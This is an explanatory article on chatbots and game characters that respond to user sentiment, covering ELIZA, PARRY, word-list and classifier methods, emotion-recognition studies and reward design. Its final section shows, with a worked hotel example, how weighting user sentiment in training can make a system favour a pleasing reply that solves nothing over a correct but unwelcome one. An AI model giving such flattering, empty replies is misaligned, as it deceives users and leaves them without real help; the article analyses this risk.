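# Chatbots and game characters that respond to the user's sentiment: how they work, whether they seem more realistic, and when they manipulate

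## What it means for a chatbot or game character to respond to sentiment

A sentiment-responsive system is a chatbot or game character whose replies change with how the user seems to feel. The software estimates whether a message sounds pleased, sad or angry, and uses the estimate to help set the tone of its reply, which may be warm, cheerful, apologetic or hostile. Some customer-service bots, companion apps and characters in role-playing games work this way. Most of the parts existed by the early 1970s. The main change since then is that language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies by predicting the next words, have taken over work that programmers once did with hand-written rules.

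Suppose a customer types, "Third time I've asked. Where is my order? This is ridiculous." A bot that ignores sentiment looks up the parcel and answers, "Your order will arrive on Thursday. Have a great day!" A bot that responds to sentiment answers, "I'm sorry you've had to ask three times. Your order will arrive on Thursday." Both replies give the same delivery date. Responding to sentiment doesn't have to mean being nice. A shopkeeper in a fantasy game might respond to the same irritable tone by snarling and raising the price.

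### Sentiment, valence and emotion labels

Sentiment is how positive or negative a message sounds, usually expressed as a label ("negative") or a score. It is closely related to what psychologists call valence, the pleasantness of a thing or a feeling. In the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note that developers of language software often use valence directly as their measure of sentiment. One word list in the chapter scores 20,000 words for valence, with "vacation" at 0.840 and "torture" at 0.115. The list also scores arousal, the energy or alertness a word conveys, with "enraged" at 0.962 and "napping" at 0.046.

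An emotion label is a finer category, such as anger, fear or gratitude. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (surprise, happiness, anger, fear, disgust and sadness), and Robert Plutchik proposed eight, adding trust and anticipation. The extra detail helps a system choose a fitting reply. "I'm furious with you" and "I'm heartbroken" are both strongly negative, so a system that keeps only the sentiment has no basis for answering the first with an apology and the second with comfort.

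Jurafsky and Martin also borrow distinctions from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who defines an emotion as a fairly brief response to an event that matters to the person. A mood lasts longer, is weaker and often has no obvious cause. An interpersonal stance is the warmth, coldness or contempt that someone shows to another person during one exchange. The sentiment a chatbot expresses in its reply is closest to a stance. The sentiment it estimates in the user could be any of the three, and a single typed line is rarely enough to tell which. The customer may be angry about the parcel, or may already have been in a bad mood.

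### The loop

Designers vary the details a good deal, but a sentiment-responsive system has four jobs to do each time the user sends something.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The late parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the user's state | The new message, perhaps with earlier ones, a voice recording or actions in a game | A sentiment score or an emotion label | Negative; anger |
| Choose the emotion of the reply | The estimate, whatever the system has stored about this user, and the designer's aims | A target tone | Apologetic and calm |
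| Produce the reply | The target tone and the content to convey | Text, speech, or a line plus a facial expression | An apology, then the delivery date |
| Update what is remembered | The estimate, the reply and the old stored values | New stored values | A third complaint on file |

The response policy is the rule for choosing how to respond to the user's sentiment. A designer can write it by hand, or the system can learn it from examples. Mirroring, which means answering in the user's own emotional tone, is about the simplest policy, but it doesn't suit every situation, since it would mean answering an angry customer with anger.

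These jobs are not always done by separate pieces of software. A language model can read the angry message and write the apology in one pass, with no score that anyone could inspect. Distinguishing the jobs still helps to locate faults. If the system mistakes a sarcastic "Great, thanks a lot" for praise when estimating sentiment, it replies cheerfully even though the policy and the wording worked as intended. Without storage, the system answers the tenth insult the same way as the first.

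### ELIZA, and what users add

The earliest well-known chatbot barely responded to sentiment. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and "me", keeps the words between them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It has no information about hatred and would handle "tickle" the same way.

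In the best-known sample conversation with ELIZA, a user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and ELIZA answers, "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED." The reply reads as sympathy, and a bot that estimated the user's sadness might well print the same words. But ELIZA produced it with a text-substitution rule and made no estimate of the user's feelings.

Weizenbaum's script imitated a type of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks back into questions, because that is one of the few conversations in which a speaker can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption and then credits the other party with background knowledge and insight.

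The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding or sympathy into the output of a simple program. It persists even in people who know how the program works. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many of ELIZA's users helped maintain the illusion by avoiding questions they expected to confuse it.

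This makes it harder to test whether responding to sentiment works. People who find a chatbot understanding would have formed some of that impression even if it had not estimated their feelings. A fair experiment therefore needs a comparison system that talks equally well but does not respond to sentiment.

### PARRY, a program with a temper

A few years later, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program much closer to the full loop. It simulated a paranoid patient, a 28-year-old post office clerk who fears that the Mafia is after him. The program had three variables, fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20 (Colby, Weber and Hilf, *Artificial Paranoia*, 1971).

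Each remark from the interviewer goes through a sorting stage. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, explain that the program matches the words against patterns that count as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Insults raise anger, physical threats raise fear, and a rise in either one raises mistrust. For fear and anger the rule is:

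new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

Here r is a fraction that depends on how provocative the remark is. With r at 0.5, an insult raises anger from 0 to 10, and a second one raises it from 10 to 15 (ignoring the small drop after each exchange). Each new insult adds less as anger approaches its ceiling.

The rates at which emotions decay shape the character just as much. After each exchange, anger falls by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. A ten-point rise in anger therefore fades over ten calm exchanges. The same rise in fear takes more than thirty, and in mistrust two hundred, which is more than a diagnostic interview is likely to contain. Every provocation also raises the minimum to which mistrust can fall, so the interviewer can never bring it all the way back to its starting level.

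The program then picks a reply from ready-made lists according to the three levels. High fear produces evasion and suspicious questions, while high anger with lower fear produces attacks. In one sample interview, the interviewer doubts the Mafia story, gets a hostile response and apologises. PARRY prints, "FORGET THE EXCUSES, YOU GUYS ARE ALL ALIKE." When mistrust is low or moderate, the variables keep falling as usual after a compliment, but above that a compliment raises anger, as if the interviewer were trying to pacify the patient. The same compliment can therefore have opposite effects depending on what came before it, which would be impossible without stored state. However, every new interview starts from the same initial values.

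Colby and colleagues admitted that PARRY understood language poorly. When the program recognised nothing in what an interviewer said, it often gave its next statement about gangsters, which looked to the interviewer like paranoid rigidity. Both early programs thus benefited from playing a character who might plausibly not listen properly.

### Affective computing

The wider field got its name in 1995 from Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, an MIT Media Laboratory technical report on computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences" emotion. The book that followed, also called *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), proposed giving computers the ability to recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them (the quotation marks are Picard's). She argues for expression with an everyday example. You have waited a long time for a colleague and are close to fury.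 If she strolls in carefree, you may lash out, but if she arrives harried and apologetic, you may forgive her and ask what happened. Her expression changes how you respond, even though she is equally late in both cases.

Picard (2005) describes the opposite case in a talk, *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*. She imagines a character who barges into a busy person's office with useless advice, fails to notice the person's growing annoyance, and winks and does a little dance when told to go away. The dance would be charming at another moment, but here it grates because it has no connection to how the person feels.

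Her definition also includes deliberately influencing emotion, so the possibility of manipulation has been part of the field since it had a name.

### Dialogue trees

Emotional response developed differently in game characters. A non-player character (NPC, a character the computer controls) usually talks through a dialogue tree. The player picks a line from a menu, the character gives a prewritten answer, and a new menu appears. Three options at each of ten forks would lead to 59,049 endings if no branches rejoined, so writers merge the branches.

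A dialogue tree can respond to the player's sentiment without estimating it. In BioWare's role-playing series *Mass Effect* and *Dragon Age*, the dialogue menu is a wheel on which friendly, neutral and hostile options generally keep the same positions, so players choose a tone when they choose a position. Some games built around relationships, such as the dating simulation *Tokimeki Memorial*, attach points to dialogue choices. The points add up to an affinity score, which records how much a character likes the player and affects later conversations. Dialogue trees are reliable but restrictive because the writer has labelled every line in advance. Once players can type or speak freely, the game has to estimate their tone, and it will sometimes get it wrong.

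### Three meanings of "more realistic"

Designers often justify making a character respond to sentiment by saying that it makes the character more realistic. "Realistic" can mean three different things here, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Human-likeness is the extent to which people mistake a system for a human or rate it as similar to one. The classic measure is the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and guess who is human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge talk for five minutes with a person and a program at once. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable program used as a baseline, 21%. Because judges passed over the real person in most of those GPT-4.5 conversations, the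 test measures how well a system fits a judge's idea of a human.

Emotional manner seems to be part of that idea. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites an earlier online test with GPT-4 in which judges said they based their verdicts mainly on linguistic style (35%) and socio-emotional traits (27%), ahead of intelligence. The judges may have been wrong about what swayed them.

Believability is how natural and consistent a character seems to people who know it is artificial. Players know that a dragon in a game isn't a person, but they can still find it unconvincing when it greets them warmly a minute after they have robbed it.

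Engagement is how long or how often people use a system. Researchers can measure it without asking users' opinions, but it doesn't show why people stay. A person may stay because the character is convincing, because it flatters them, or because leaving has become awkward.

Colby and colleagues reported that 23 of the 25 psychiatrists who had interviewed the program PARRY called it paranoid; the other two thought it brain-damaged. Colby and Hilf then sent out pairs of transcripts, one from a real patient and one from the program, and asked which was which. Of the psychiatrists who replied, 21 of 41 chose correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists, about what chance would give. That is a good result for the human-likeness of the transcripts, but Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves.

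PARRY was a poor conversation partner. In one sample interview, the interviewer suggests that PARRY is paranoid and then that it belongs in hospital. Its fear and anger levels rise, and it accuses the interviewer of planning electric shocks. When the interviewer promises that this won't happen, PARRY prints "BYE" and accepts no more English input. A version that accepted every apology would have kept people typing for longer, but it would have given the psychiatrists less reason to call it paranoid.

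## How a system estimates the user's sentiment

The simplest programs estimate a user's sentiment by looking up the words of a message in a list that scores each word as positive or negative. Others use a classifier, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled examples, and newer systems often give the whole conversation to a language model. The more complex methods use more context, but their errors are harder to trace.

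### Word lists

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a free program that scores the sentiment of short social media posts using a word list and a few grammar rules. Hutto and Gilbert gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms, and ten people rated each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500, dropping those that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely. "Great" averaged 3.1, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The raters were told to give the score that "most other people" would choose, so the scores are their guesses at a common opinion.

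To measure how much emphasis matters, Hutto and Gilbert wrote variants of 30 tweets that differed only in punctuation, capitals or intensifying words, and had 30 people rate them. An exclamation mark made a tweet about 0.29 points more intense, an intensifier such as "extremely" did the same, and capital letters added 0.73. VADER applies these amounts in the direction of the word's sentiment, so "really" makes "horrible" more negative. A negation among the three preceding words multiplies a word's score by −0.74, so "not great" is negative, but less strongly than "great" is positive. When a sentence contains "but", the program halves the scores before it and raises those after it by 50%.

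VADER then adds everything up to a sum x and converts it:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

The square root is always larger than x, so the score stays between −1 and 1, and each extra strong word moves it less than the one before. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, say the 15 approximates the largest sum they expect. Hutto and Gilbert treat scores above 0.05 as positive and scores below −0.05 as negative. The table shows the calculation for six messages, with "great" and "horrible" as the only words that have scores of their own.

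| Message | Working | x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is horrible. | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.54 |
| The service is really horrible! | −2.5 − 0.293 − 0.292 | −3.085 | −0.62 |
| The service isn't great. | 3.1 × −0.74 | −2.294 | −0.51 |
| The food is great, but the service is horrible. | 3.1 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 | −2.2 | −0.49 |
| Oh great, the same screen again | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Oh GREAT, the same screen again! | 3.1 + 0.733 + 0.292 | 4.125 | 0.73 |

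The first four scores are sensible. The last two have the wrong sign, and the rules for emphasis raise the score further as the customer gets angrier. A bot that thanks people for positive feedback would therefore thank this customer even though she is annoyed. The code includes a hand-entered value of −2 for "yeah right", one of seven idioms it treats specially. But almost any word of praise can be sarcastic, depending on the situation, and VADER has no information about the situation.

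Hutto and Gilbert nevertheless reported that VADER sorted tweets into positive, neutral and negative better than individual people did, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.84. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of the cases deserving that label that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct answer in this test was the average judgement of 20 raters. This favours VADER over any single person, because one person's judgement will stray from the average, while VADER's word scores are themselves averages. The result shows that VADER matches the usual reading of a tweet, but it is weak evidence of what the writers felt. VADER's lasting advantages are that it runs almost instantly on an ordinary laptop and that a developer can trace a bad score to the word responsible.

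### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier learns its own cues, which need not be single words, from examples that people have labeled. The way people label them limits what the classifier can learn. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides one of the most detailed sets of examples, with 58,009 Reddit comments sorted into 27 emotions plus neutral. Its categories separate annoyance from anger and include gratitude, remorse and confusion, which a customer-service bot could use.

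Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three agreed on any label. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They saw the comment without its author or forum, and chose the emotion or emotions they thought the writer had expressed. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Most comments had just three raters, so agreement among three usually meant that all of them agreed.

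Demszky and colleagues then trained BERT, an existing language model from Google, on these comments. They added a final layer that produces 28 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category. The model scores each category independently, so a comment can count as both surprise and amusement. Training adjusts the model until its numbers come close to the raters' labels. The team used 80% of the comments for training and kept 10% for the final test.

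The classifier made more mistakes when it used finer labels. Its average F1 was 0.46 with the full set of labels, 0.64 when they were merged into Ekman's six basic emotions plus neutral, and 0.69 with only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

The classifier's performance varied widely between emotions. It did best on those with obvious marker words, where a word list would also have done fairly well. For gratitude, precision was 0.79 and recall 0.95, probably because grateful people tend to write "thanks". For annoyance, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.63. If a support bot apologised whenever this classifier detected annoyance, and its customers wrote like the Reddit users, about three in four apologies would go to people the raters would not have judged annoyed.

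Before training, the team removed every label that only one rater had chosen, then every comment left without a label. About 93% of the comments remained. The published scores therefore measure how well the classifier predicts labels that at least two raters chose, and they exclude some of the comments that raters found hardest to interpret. A chatbot has to respond to messages like these too. The labels are also the raters' guesses, so even a perfect score would only show that the classifier matched those guesses.

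### Language models that use the whole conversation

A language model can estimate emotion without training on labelled examples. The developer includes the conversation in the prompt and asks the model what the user feels. Earlier turns can clarify an ambiguous line. For example, if a customer has already reported a frozen screen twice, "Oh great, the same screen again" is probably sarcastic.

Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on two collections of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* and one of everyday exchanges. Each prompt contained all the preceding turns and the speakers' names. Weighted F1 scores, which count common emotions more heavily, ranged from 0.315 to 0.769 across models and collections.

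The best score came from the everyday exchanges, where 83% of lines are neutral. On the same exchanges, the model scored 0.410 when every emotion counted equally, and only 0.129 on fear. A companion app that used it would do well on small talk but badly in the rare moments when the user is frightened.

In the everyday exchanges, all four models did worst on lines with negations or exclamation marks, getting roughly 45–50% of them wrong. VADER has explicit rules for both, but it only separates positive from negative. Telling emotions apart is harder because an exclamation mark fits joy, anger and surprise equally well.

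Ben Khalifa and colleagues suspected that some of these errors lay in the labels. They had four new people label samples of the dialogue and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. Four or more of the five agreed in only 35% of cases, and most of those lines were neutral. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

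Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree 60% of the time and chance would give 40%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. Across four collections, kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. Ben Khalifa and colleagues argue that many of the models' apparent mistakes are defensible readings, and propose a different test, in which a second language model judges whether a proposed label is plausible. That seems a fairer way to grade models, but it helps a chatbot less, because the chatbot still has to choose one reply.

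*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of outside labellers by having users label their own feelings. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money, friends or politics. As they talked, they could tag any turn with one of 20 feelings and its strength, and afterwards they reviewed their tags. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then predicted the tags turn by turn.

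Ten of the models had F1 scores between 0.133 and 0.141, and the eleventh scored 0.106. Exact matching counts near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous" as different answers, so Lubrano and colleagues also gave partial credit for close answers. With partial credit, the best score was 0.278. The models ranged from leading systems in spring 2026 to much weaker ones, but their scores for naming the feeling were nearly the same.

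The models tracked feelings worst in conversations where the user's mood was declining, with a partial-credit score of 0.195, against 0.287 where it was improving. The score was also lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.202) than for the others (0.310), although the groups had only five and six people. If this pattern holds more widely, estimates are least accurate for the users who most need a careful reply.

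Naming a user's emotion and choosing a suitable reply were largely separate skills. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant had preferred, at 64.6% where guessing gives 50%, but it had no such lead in naming emotions.

### Voices and faces

Text leaves out tone of voice, which normally helps a listener catch the sarcasm in "Oh great". In the relabelling exercise by Ben Khalifa and colleagues, people agreed most on the *Friends* collection for which they had more than text (κ = 0.43) and least on the other *Friends* collection (κ = 0.14). This is consistent with sound and picture helping, but the second collection also uses vaguer labels, such as "peaceful" and "powerful".

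Many voice interfaces turn speech into text and analyse only the words, so a delighted "Oh great" and a weary one become identical. To use tone, a system has to analyse a recording of the user's voice as well as the transcript.

A camera can capture the user's reactions while the system is still talking. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, built a system that watches the user through a webcam while a language model explains something. It estimates probabilities for seven expressions, such as happiness, surprise and anger, and converts them into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. If the user seems confused, the explanation can switch to simpler language partway through.

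Switching styles takes under 10 milliseconds, and most of the delay is deliberate. To avoid reacting to noise, the software smooths its readings so that a blink doesn't count as an emotion, waits for the evidence to persist, changes style only at the end of a sentence, and then waits three seconds before it can change again.

In one study, 20 participants spent an average of 73 seconds getting an explanation from Aura, compared with 93 from GPT-4o and 100 from the unmodified model Aura is built on. They did about equally well on the questions that followed. But Schuchert and Holz did not test a version that made the same changes without watching the user's face, so the shorter times may come from shorter and simpler explanations.

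To protect privacy, Aura analyses the face on the local computer, passes only the emotion estimates to the rest of the system, and neither stores nor transmits the video. Schuchert and Holz warn that software that reads emotion from faces can perform worse for some ethnicities, ages and cultures, and can misread people with facial paralysis.

Psychologists also disagree about whether a face shows what a person feels. In Ekman's theory, each basic emotion has a characteristic expression that people across cultures recognise, and face-reading software generally uses his categories. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged this approach in a 2019 review, arguing that facial movements vary with culture and situation, and that a scowl may mean concentration as easily as anger. Software may therefore identify a scowl correctly and still be wrong about the feeling. Schuchert and Holz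 accept this point and treat expressions as noisy evidence.

### Detected and reported emotion in a talking robot

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared the emotions software detected with those users said they felt. Twenty volunteers aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. The robot was "proactive", meaning it led the conversation and tried to evoke a particular emotion. The target emotions included surprise, disgust and anger in the first conversation, and the target was always happiness in the second. After each conversation, the user picked the emotion they had felt from a chart arranged by pleasantness and energy.

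The system made two separate estimates of the user's sentiment. One program classified the user's facial expression, and GPT-4 analysed a transcript of the conversation every three turns, without access to tone of voice.

The face program's result matched the user's own report 23.8% of the time, counting only the emotions the program could report, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In 40 conversations, it detected disgust 14 times and anger 11 times, while users mostly reported happiness (14), calmness (9) or attention (8). Of the eight users who said they had felt attentive, it classified five as disgusted.

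Dragut and colleagues call this the "poker face" effect. They suggest that people look serious when they concentrate on talking to a machine, and that the software wrongly classifies this expression as hostile. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group talking to a human. The laboratory may also have made people stiffer than they would be at home.

GPT-4 matched the self-report 45% of the time, across a wider range of emotions. It identified 12 of the 14 cases of happiness, but missed seven of the eight cases of attention and seven of the nine of calmness. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right in 14 of the 40 conversations, or 35%, so analysing the words improved accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

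The self-reports are better evidence of the user's feelings than a stranger's label, but they are also flawed. Each one reduces five minutes to a single label, and users who noticed that the robot was trying to cheer them up may have reported happiness to go along with it.

Users rated the statement that the robot understood their emotions at 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second, even though the system's better estimate was wrong more often than right. This is another example of the ELIZA effect, and it shows that a high rating for empathy is poor evidence of accurate recognition.

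### Errors that matter most for the reply

A system that mistakes mild annoyance for a neutral mood gives a slightly flat answer. Missing sarcasm is worse, because the system then gets the sentiment backwards. Language models have the context they need to catch sarcasm, but it is less clear how often they do so in live conversations. The models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested made many errors on lines containing interjections such as "oh" and "ugh", although the count doesn't separate sarcasm from sincere exclamations.

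Mixed feelings are hard to handle even when the system catches every cue. VADER's −0.49 for the great food and horrible service is a reasonable average, but a good reply would acknowledge both the praise and the complaint, and the single score doesn't show them separately. In the robot study, GPT-4 also tended to confuse the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. If someone described having been scared and then finding the episode funny, GPT-4 could label them frightened, and a system that responded to that label would comfort someone who was enjoying the story.

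Masked feelings are even harder to estimate, because there may be no evidence of them, as when an upset user types "it's fine." Dragut and colleagues suggest that when a user looks serious but uses cheerful words for some time, the agent should ask how they are finding the conversation. This uses a turn, but it lets the user correct the estimate.

Culture and dialect affect both the words people use and the labels raters give them. VADER scores "the bomb" at +3 and "bad ass" at +1.5 as special cases, because a literal reading would make both negative. It reads another community's slang literally until someone adds those phrases. VADER's documentation, *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, recommends ten independent raters for each new entry, but if they don't speak the dialect, their average will be wrong too. The GoEmotions labels come from Indian raters interpreting comments by Reddit users,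 who are disproportionately young and male. Demszky and colleagues point to evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions, but that evidence concerns tone of voice. All the AttuneBench participants were native English speakers in the United States, so its results can't show how well language models do with anyone else.

An emotion label also doesn't identify the target of the emotion. The robot's users expressed anger about drought and about people who don't recycle, neither of which the robot had caused. A support bot that detects anger in "My landlord still hasn't fixed the heating" may apologise as if it had caused the problem. In a game, a shopkeeper could take offence and raise prices because a player swore about the monster outside. To avoid such mistakes, the system has to estimate the target as well as the emotion. A language model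 can do this if the developer asks for both, but VADER's single score doesn't include the target.

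## How a system chooses a positive or negative reply

A system that has correctly estimated the user's sentiment still needs a response policy to choose the emotion of its reply. Suppose a hotel chatbot receives this message at eleven at night: "You've LOST my booking. My kids are asleep on the suitcases. You people are useless." The table shows only the opening line of the reply under each of six policies, since any of the replies could go on to offer a room nearby.

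| Policy | Opening line | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the emotion | "That's outrageous! I'd be furious too!" | Keeps the anger going, and sounds odd from the hotel's own bot |
| Lift the mood | "Don't worry, we'll turn this night around!" | Seems to make light of the problem |
| Calm and apologise | "I'm so sorry. You shouldn't be stuck in a lobby with your children." | May accept blame before anyone has checked what happened |
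| Stay neutral | "I can't find your booking. Here is what I can do." | Sounds cold |
| Set a limit | "I'll keep looking for a room, but please don't insult the staff." | Out of proportion to one harsh word |
| Hand over to a person | "I'm passing you to the night manager, with your details." | Useless if nobody is on duty |

Designers can combine these responses. The bot might apologise once, set out the options neutrally, and call the night manager if the customer rejects them. A tired parent who calls the bot "useless" once hardly needs a warning, though someone making a tenth personal insult might. The bot should also have a trigger other than anger for calling the manager, because a polite customer with the same lost booking needs a room just as much and would otherwise get worse service.

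Mirroring works better for a guest who writes that she has just got engaged and wants to book the same room again.

### When a negative reply is right

A negative reply is sometimes kinder than a positive one. *Eliciting Emotion Improvements with Chat-based Dialogue Systems* (Lubis, 2019), a doctoral thesis on chatbots that improve people's moods, gives the example of a user who says the day was terrible and work went badly. Replying "I'm glad to hear that!" would be positive but hurtful. "That's too bad" expresses a negative emotion but is more likely to make the user feel better. A designer therefore has to decide whether the policy should control the sentiment of the reply or its effect on the user's sentiment.

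Sometimes the right reply leaves the user less happy. Someone who writes at two in the morning, "I'm going to email my boss exactly what I think of her," may be better off reading "I'd sleep on that" than encouragement. When a user keeps sending insults, briefly setting a limit is more honest than apologizing again for no specific mistake. A hotel bot can do this firmly in a neutral tone, without sounding angry, whereas a game character can answer with open contempt, as PARRY did, because the player wants to interact with that character.

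### Thresholds and instructions

The simplest way to build a policy is to cut the sentiment score into bands and attach an instruction to each. Suppose a designer uses the word-list program VADER to score messages and a language model to write the replies. The rules might be:

- below −0.6: apologise once, then give the next step
- from −0.6 to −0.05: acknowledge the problem in a few words, then answer
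- from −0.05 to 0.05: just answer
- above 0.05: answer cheerfully

Ordinary code finds the band and adds that band's instruction to the model's prompt. A developer can read the whole policy in a minute and change any line.

Small differences in wording can change the reply when score bands have fixed cutoffs. VADER gives "The service is horrible." a score of −0.54 and "The service is really horrible!" −0.62, so a bot with a cutoff between those scores apologises only to the second customer. The designer can make the tone steadier by having the bot start apologising at −0.6 and stop only when the score rises above −0.3. This doesn't help with sarcastic praise, which VADER scores as positive and the bot would answer cheerfully.

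Researchers were writing rules of this general kind for spoken systems by 2009, and they found that reacting to users' sentiment helped build rapport. But the rules multiply quickly. A telephone system for bus information studied in 2018 had 212 reply templates, and someone would have had to decide by hand which suited which mood.

### Sentiment as a training signal

Reinforcement learning replaces hand-written rules with trial and error. The system tries out replies, receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and becomes more likely to make the choices that earned more reward. For a system that completes tasks, the reward usually depends on whether it succeeded and how long it took. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, added the user's sentiment to the reward and tested this on the bus-information system.

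To build a sentiment detector, Shi and Yu first labelled 517 turns from 50 recorded calls to a bus information line. They found 253 negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive turns. The detector combined the caller's voice and words with behaviour such as asking to start over or pressing buttons instead of speaking. The most informative behavioural sign was how many times the caller had interrupted so far.

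Their baseline reward was 20 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each further turn. In the new version, a turn in which the user showed some sign of sentiment earned

reward = −5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

where each P is the probability that the detector gives to that label. A turn rated 80% negative and 20% neutral thus costs 4.2 points instead of 1.

Shi and Yu trained the system on simulated callers. They took each simulated caller's sentiment score from a recorded call that had reached a similar point. The best version, which also penalised repeated questions and interruptions, completed 94.3% of tasks, compared with 92.4% for the baseline, and its conversations were shorter.

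The gain is small, and it's unclear whether sentiment caused it. Only 36% of turns had a matching moment in the recordings. In the simplest version, the other turns got the sentiment of a randomly chosen moment, but that version reached 93.8%. Nearly all the recorded sentiment was neutral or negative, so the sentiment scores may have acted mostly as a larger penalty for each extra turn.

In another experiment, Shi and Yu trained the system to imitate recorded calls, with the detected sentiment as an extra input. In one example, the system asks where the caller would like to leave from, and the caller answers only "Yeah", which counts as negative sentiment. A version without the sentiment input repeated the question, while the version with it asked again and added an example of what to say. It learned to do this without being given a rule. Its reply offered the frustrated caller more help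 but was no warmer.

In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an open-ended chatbot with a reward based on the user's predicted reaction. They built a predictor that takes the user's message and the system's reply and estimates the sentiment of the user's next message. It was right about 71% of the time. During training, a reply earned more reward the more positive the predicted reaction. The finished chatbot did not use the predictor to compare candidate replies as it talked.

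For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained a second chatbot on the sentiment of its own replies, so it learned to sound positive. When a test user recalled freezing when it was their turn on a roller coaster, the second chatbot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The look-ahead version answered, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared," which is less cheerful but fits what the user said.

Crowd workers rated replies to 50 dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5. For empathy, the look-ahead chatbot averaged 3.33, the chatbot trained to sound positive 3.18, the one with no sentiment reward 3.01, and the human replies 3.65. The look-ahead chatbot had a larger lead over the other chatbots in relevance, averaging 3.59 against 3.19 for the one trained to sound positive and 3.17 for the one with no sentiment reward. The raters were reading other people's conversations, so the scores measure how empathetic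 the replies looked to an onlooker.

Lubis pursued the same goal, which she describes as "invisible to the user", by having people supply replies likely to produce a positive emotion. She then trained a chatbot to imitate those replies, rather than rewarding it for good reactions. The chatbot also tracked the user's emotion across turns. In a test of 100 exchanges with 20 judges each, it scored 3.39 out of 5 for positive emotional impact, against 3.22 for a version that didn't track emotion. Their naturalness scores were practically the same (3.27 and 3.26).

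The winning replies were short and rather bland. "Good" made up 13.5% of their content words, compared with 4.9% for the other version. When a test user said they were proud of getting so far, the chatbot answered, "i'm glad to hear." Lubis points out that people do much the same when they know little about the situation. Saying something pleasant and vague may be the safest way for a chatbot to raise a stranger's mood in one turn.

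She separates this one-turn aim from improvement over a whole conversation. There, the system would first ask what went wrong at work, learn that the user missed a deadline, and then offer encouragement. *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022) describes a system that plans this way. It tends to ask about the user's situation early on, while a system without this planning goes straight to comforting them.

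### Weighing sentiment against success

Once a reward includes both the task and the user's sentiment, someone has to decide how much each counts. The simplest form is

R = success + λ × sentiment

where success is 1 if the reply solves the problem and 0 if not, sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the weight on sentiment.

Return to the hotel lobby. Reply A says that the customer booked for the wrong night, that the hotel is full, and that a room is free two miles away. It is correct and unwelcome, and scores 1 for success and −0.5 for sentiment. Reply B says that the customer has every right to be upset and that the hotel will put everything right. It does nothing, but it pleases, and scores 0 and +0.8. The rewards are

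- A: 1 − 0.5λ
- B: 0.8λ

The correct and pleasing replies score equally when 1 = 1.3λ, or λ ≈ 0.77. Training favours the correct reply below that value and the pleasing one above it.

| λ | Reward for A | Reward for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.77 | 0.615 | 0.616 | Almost a tie |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

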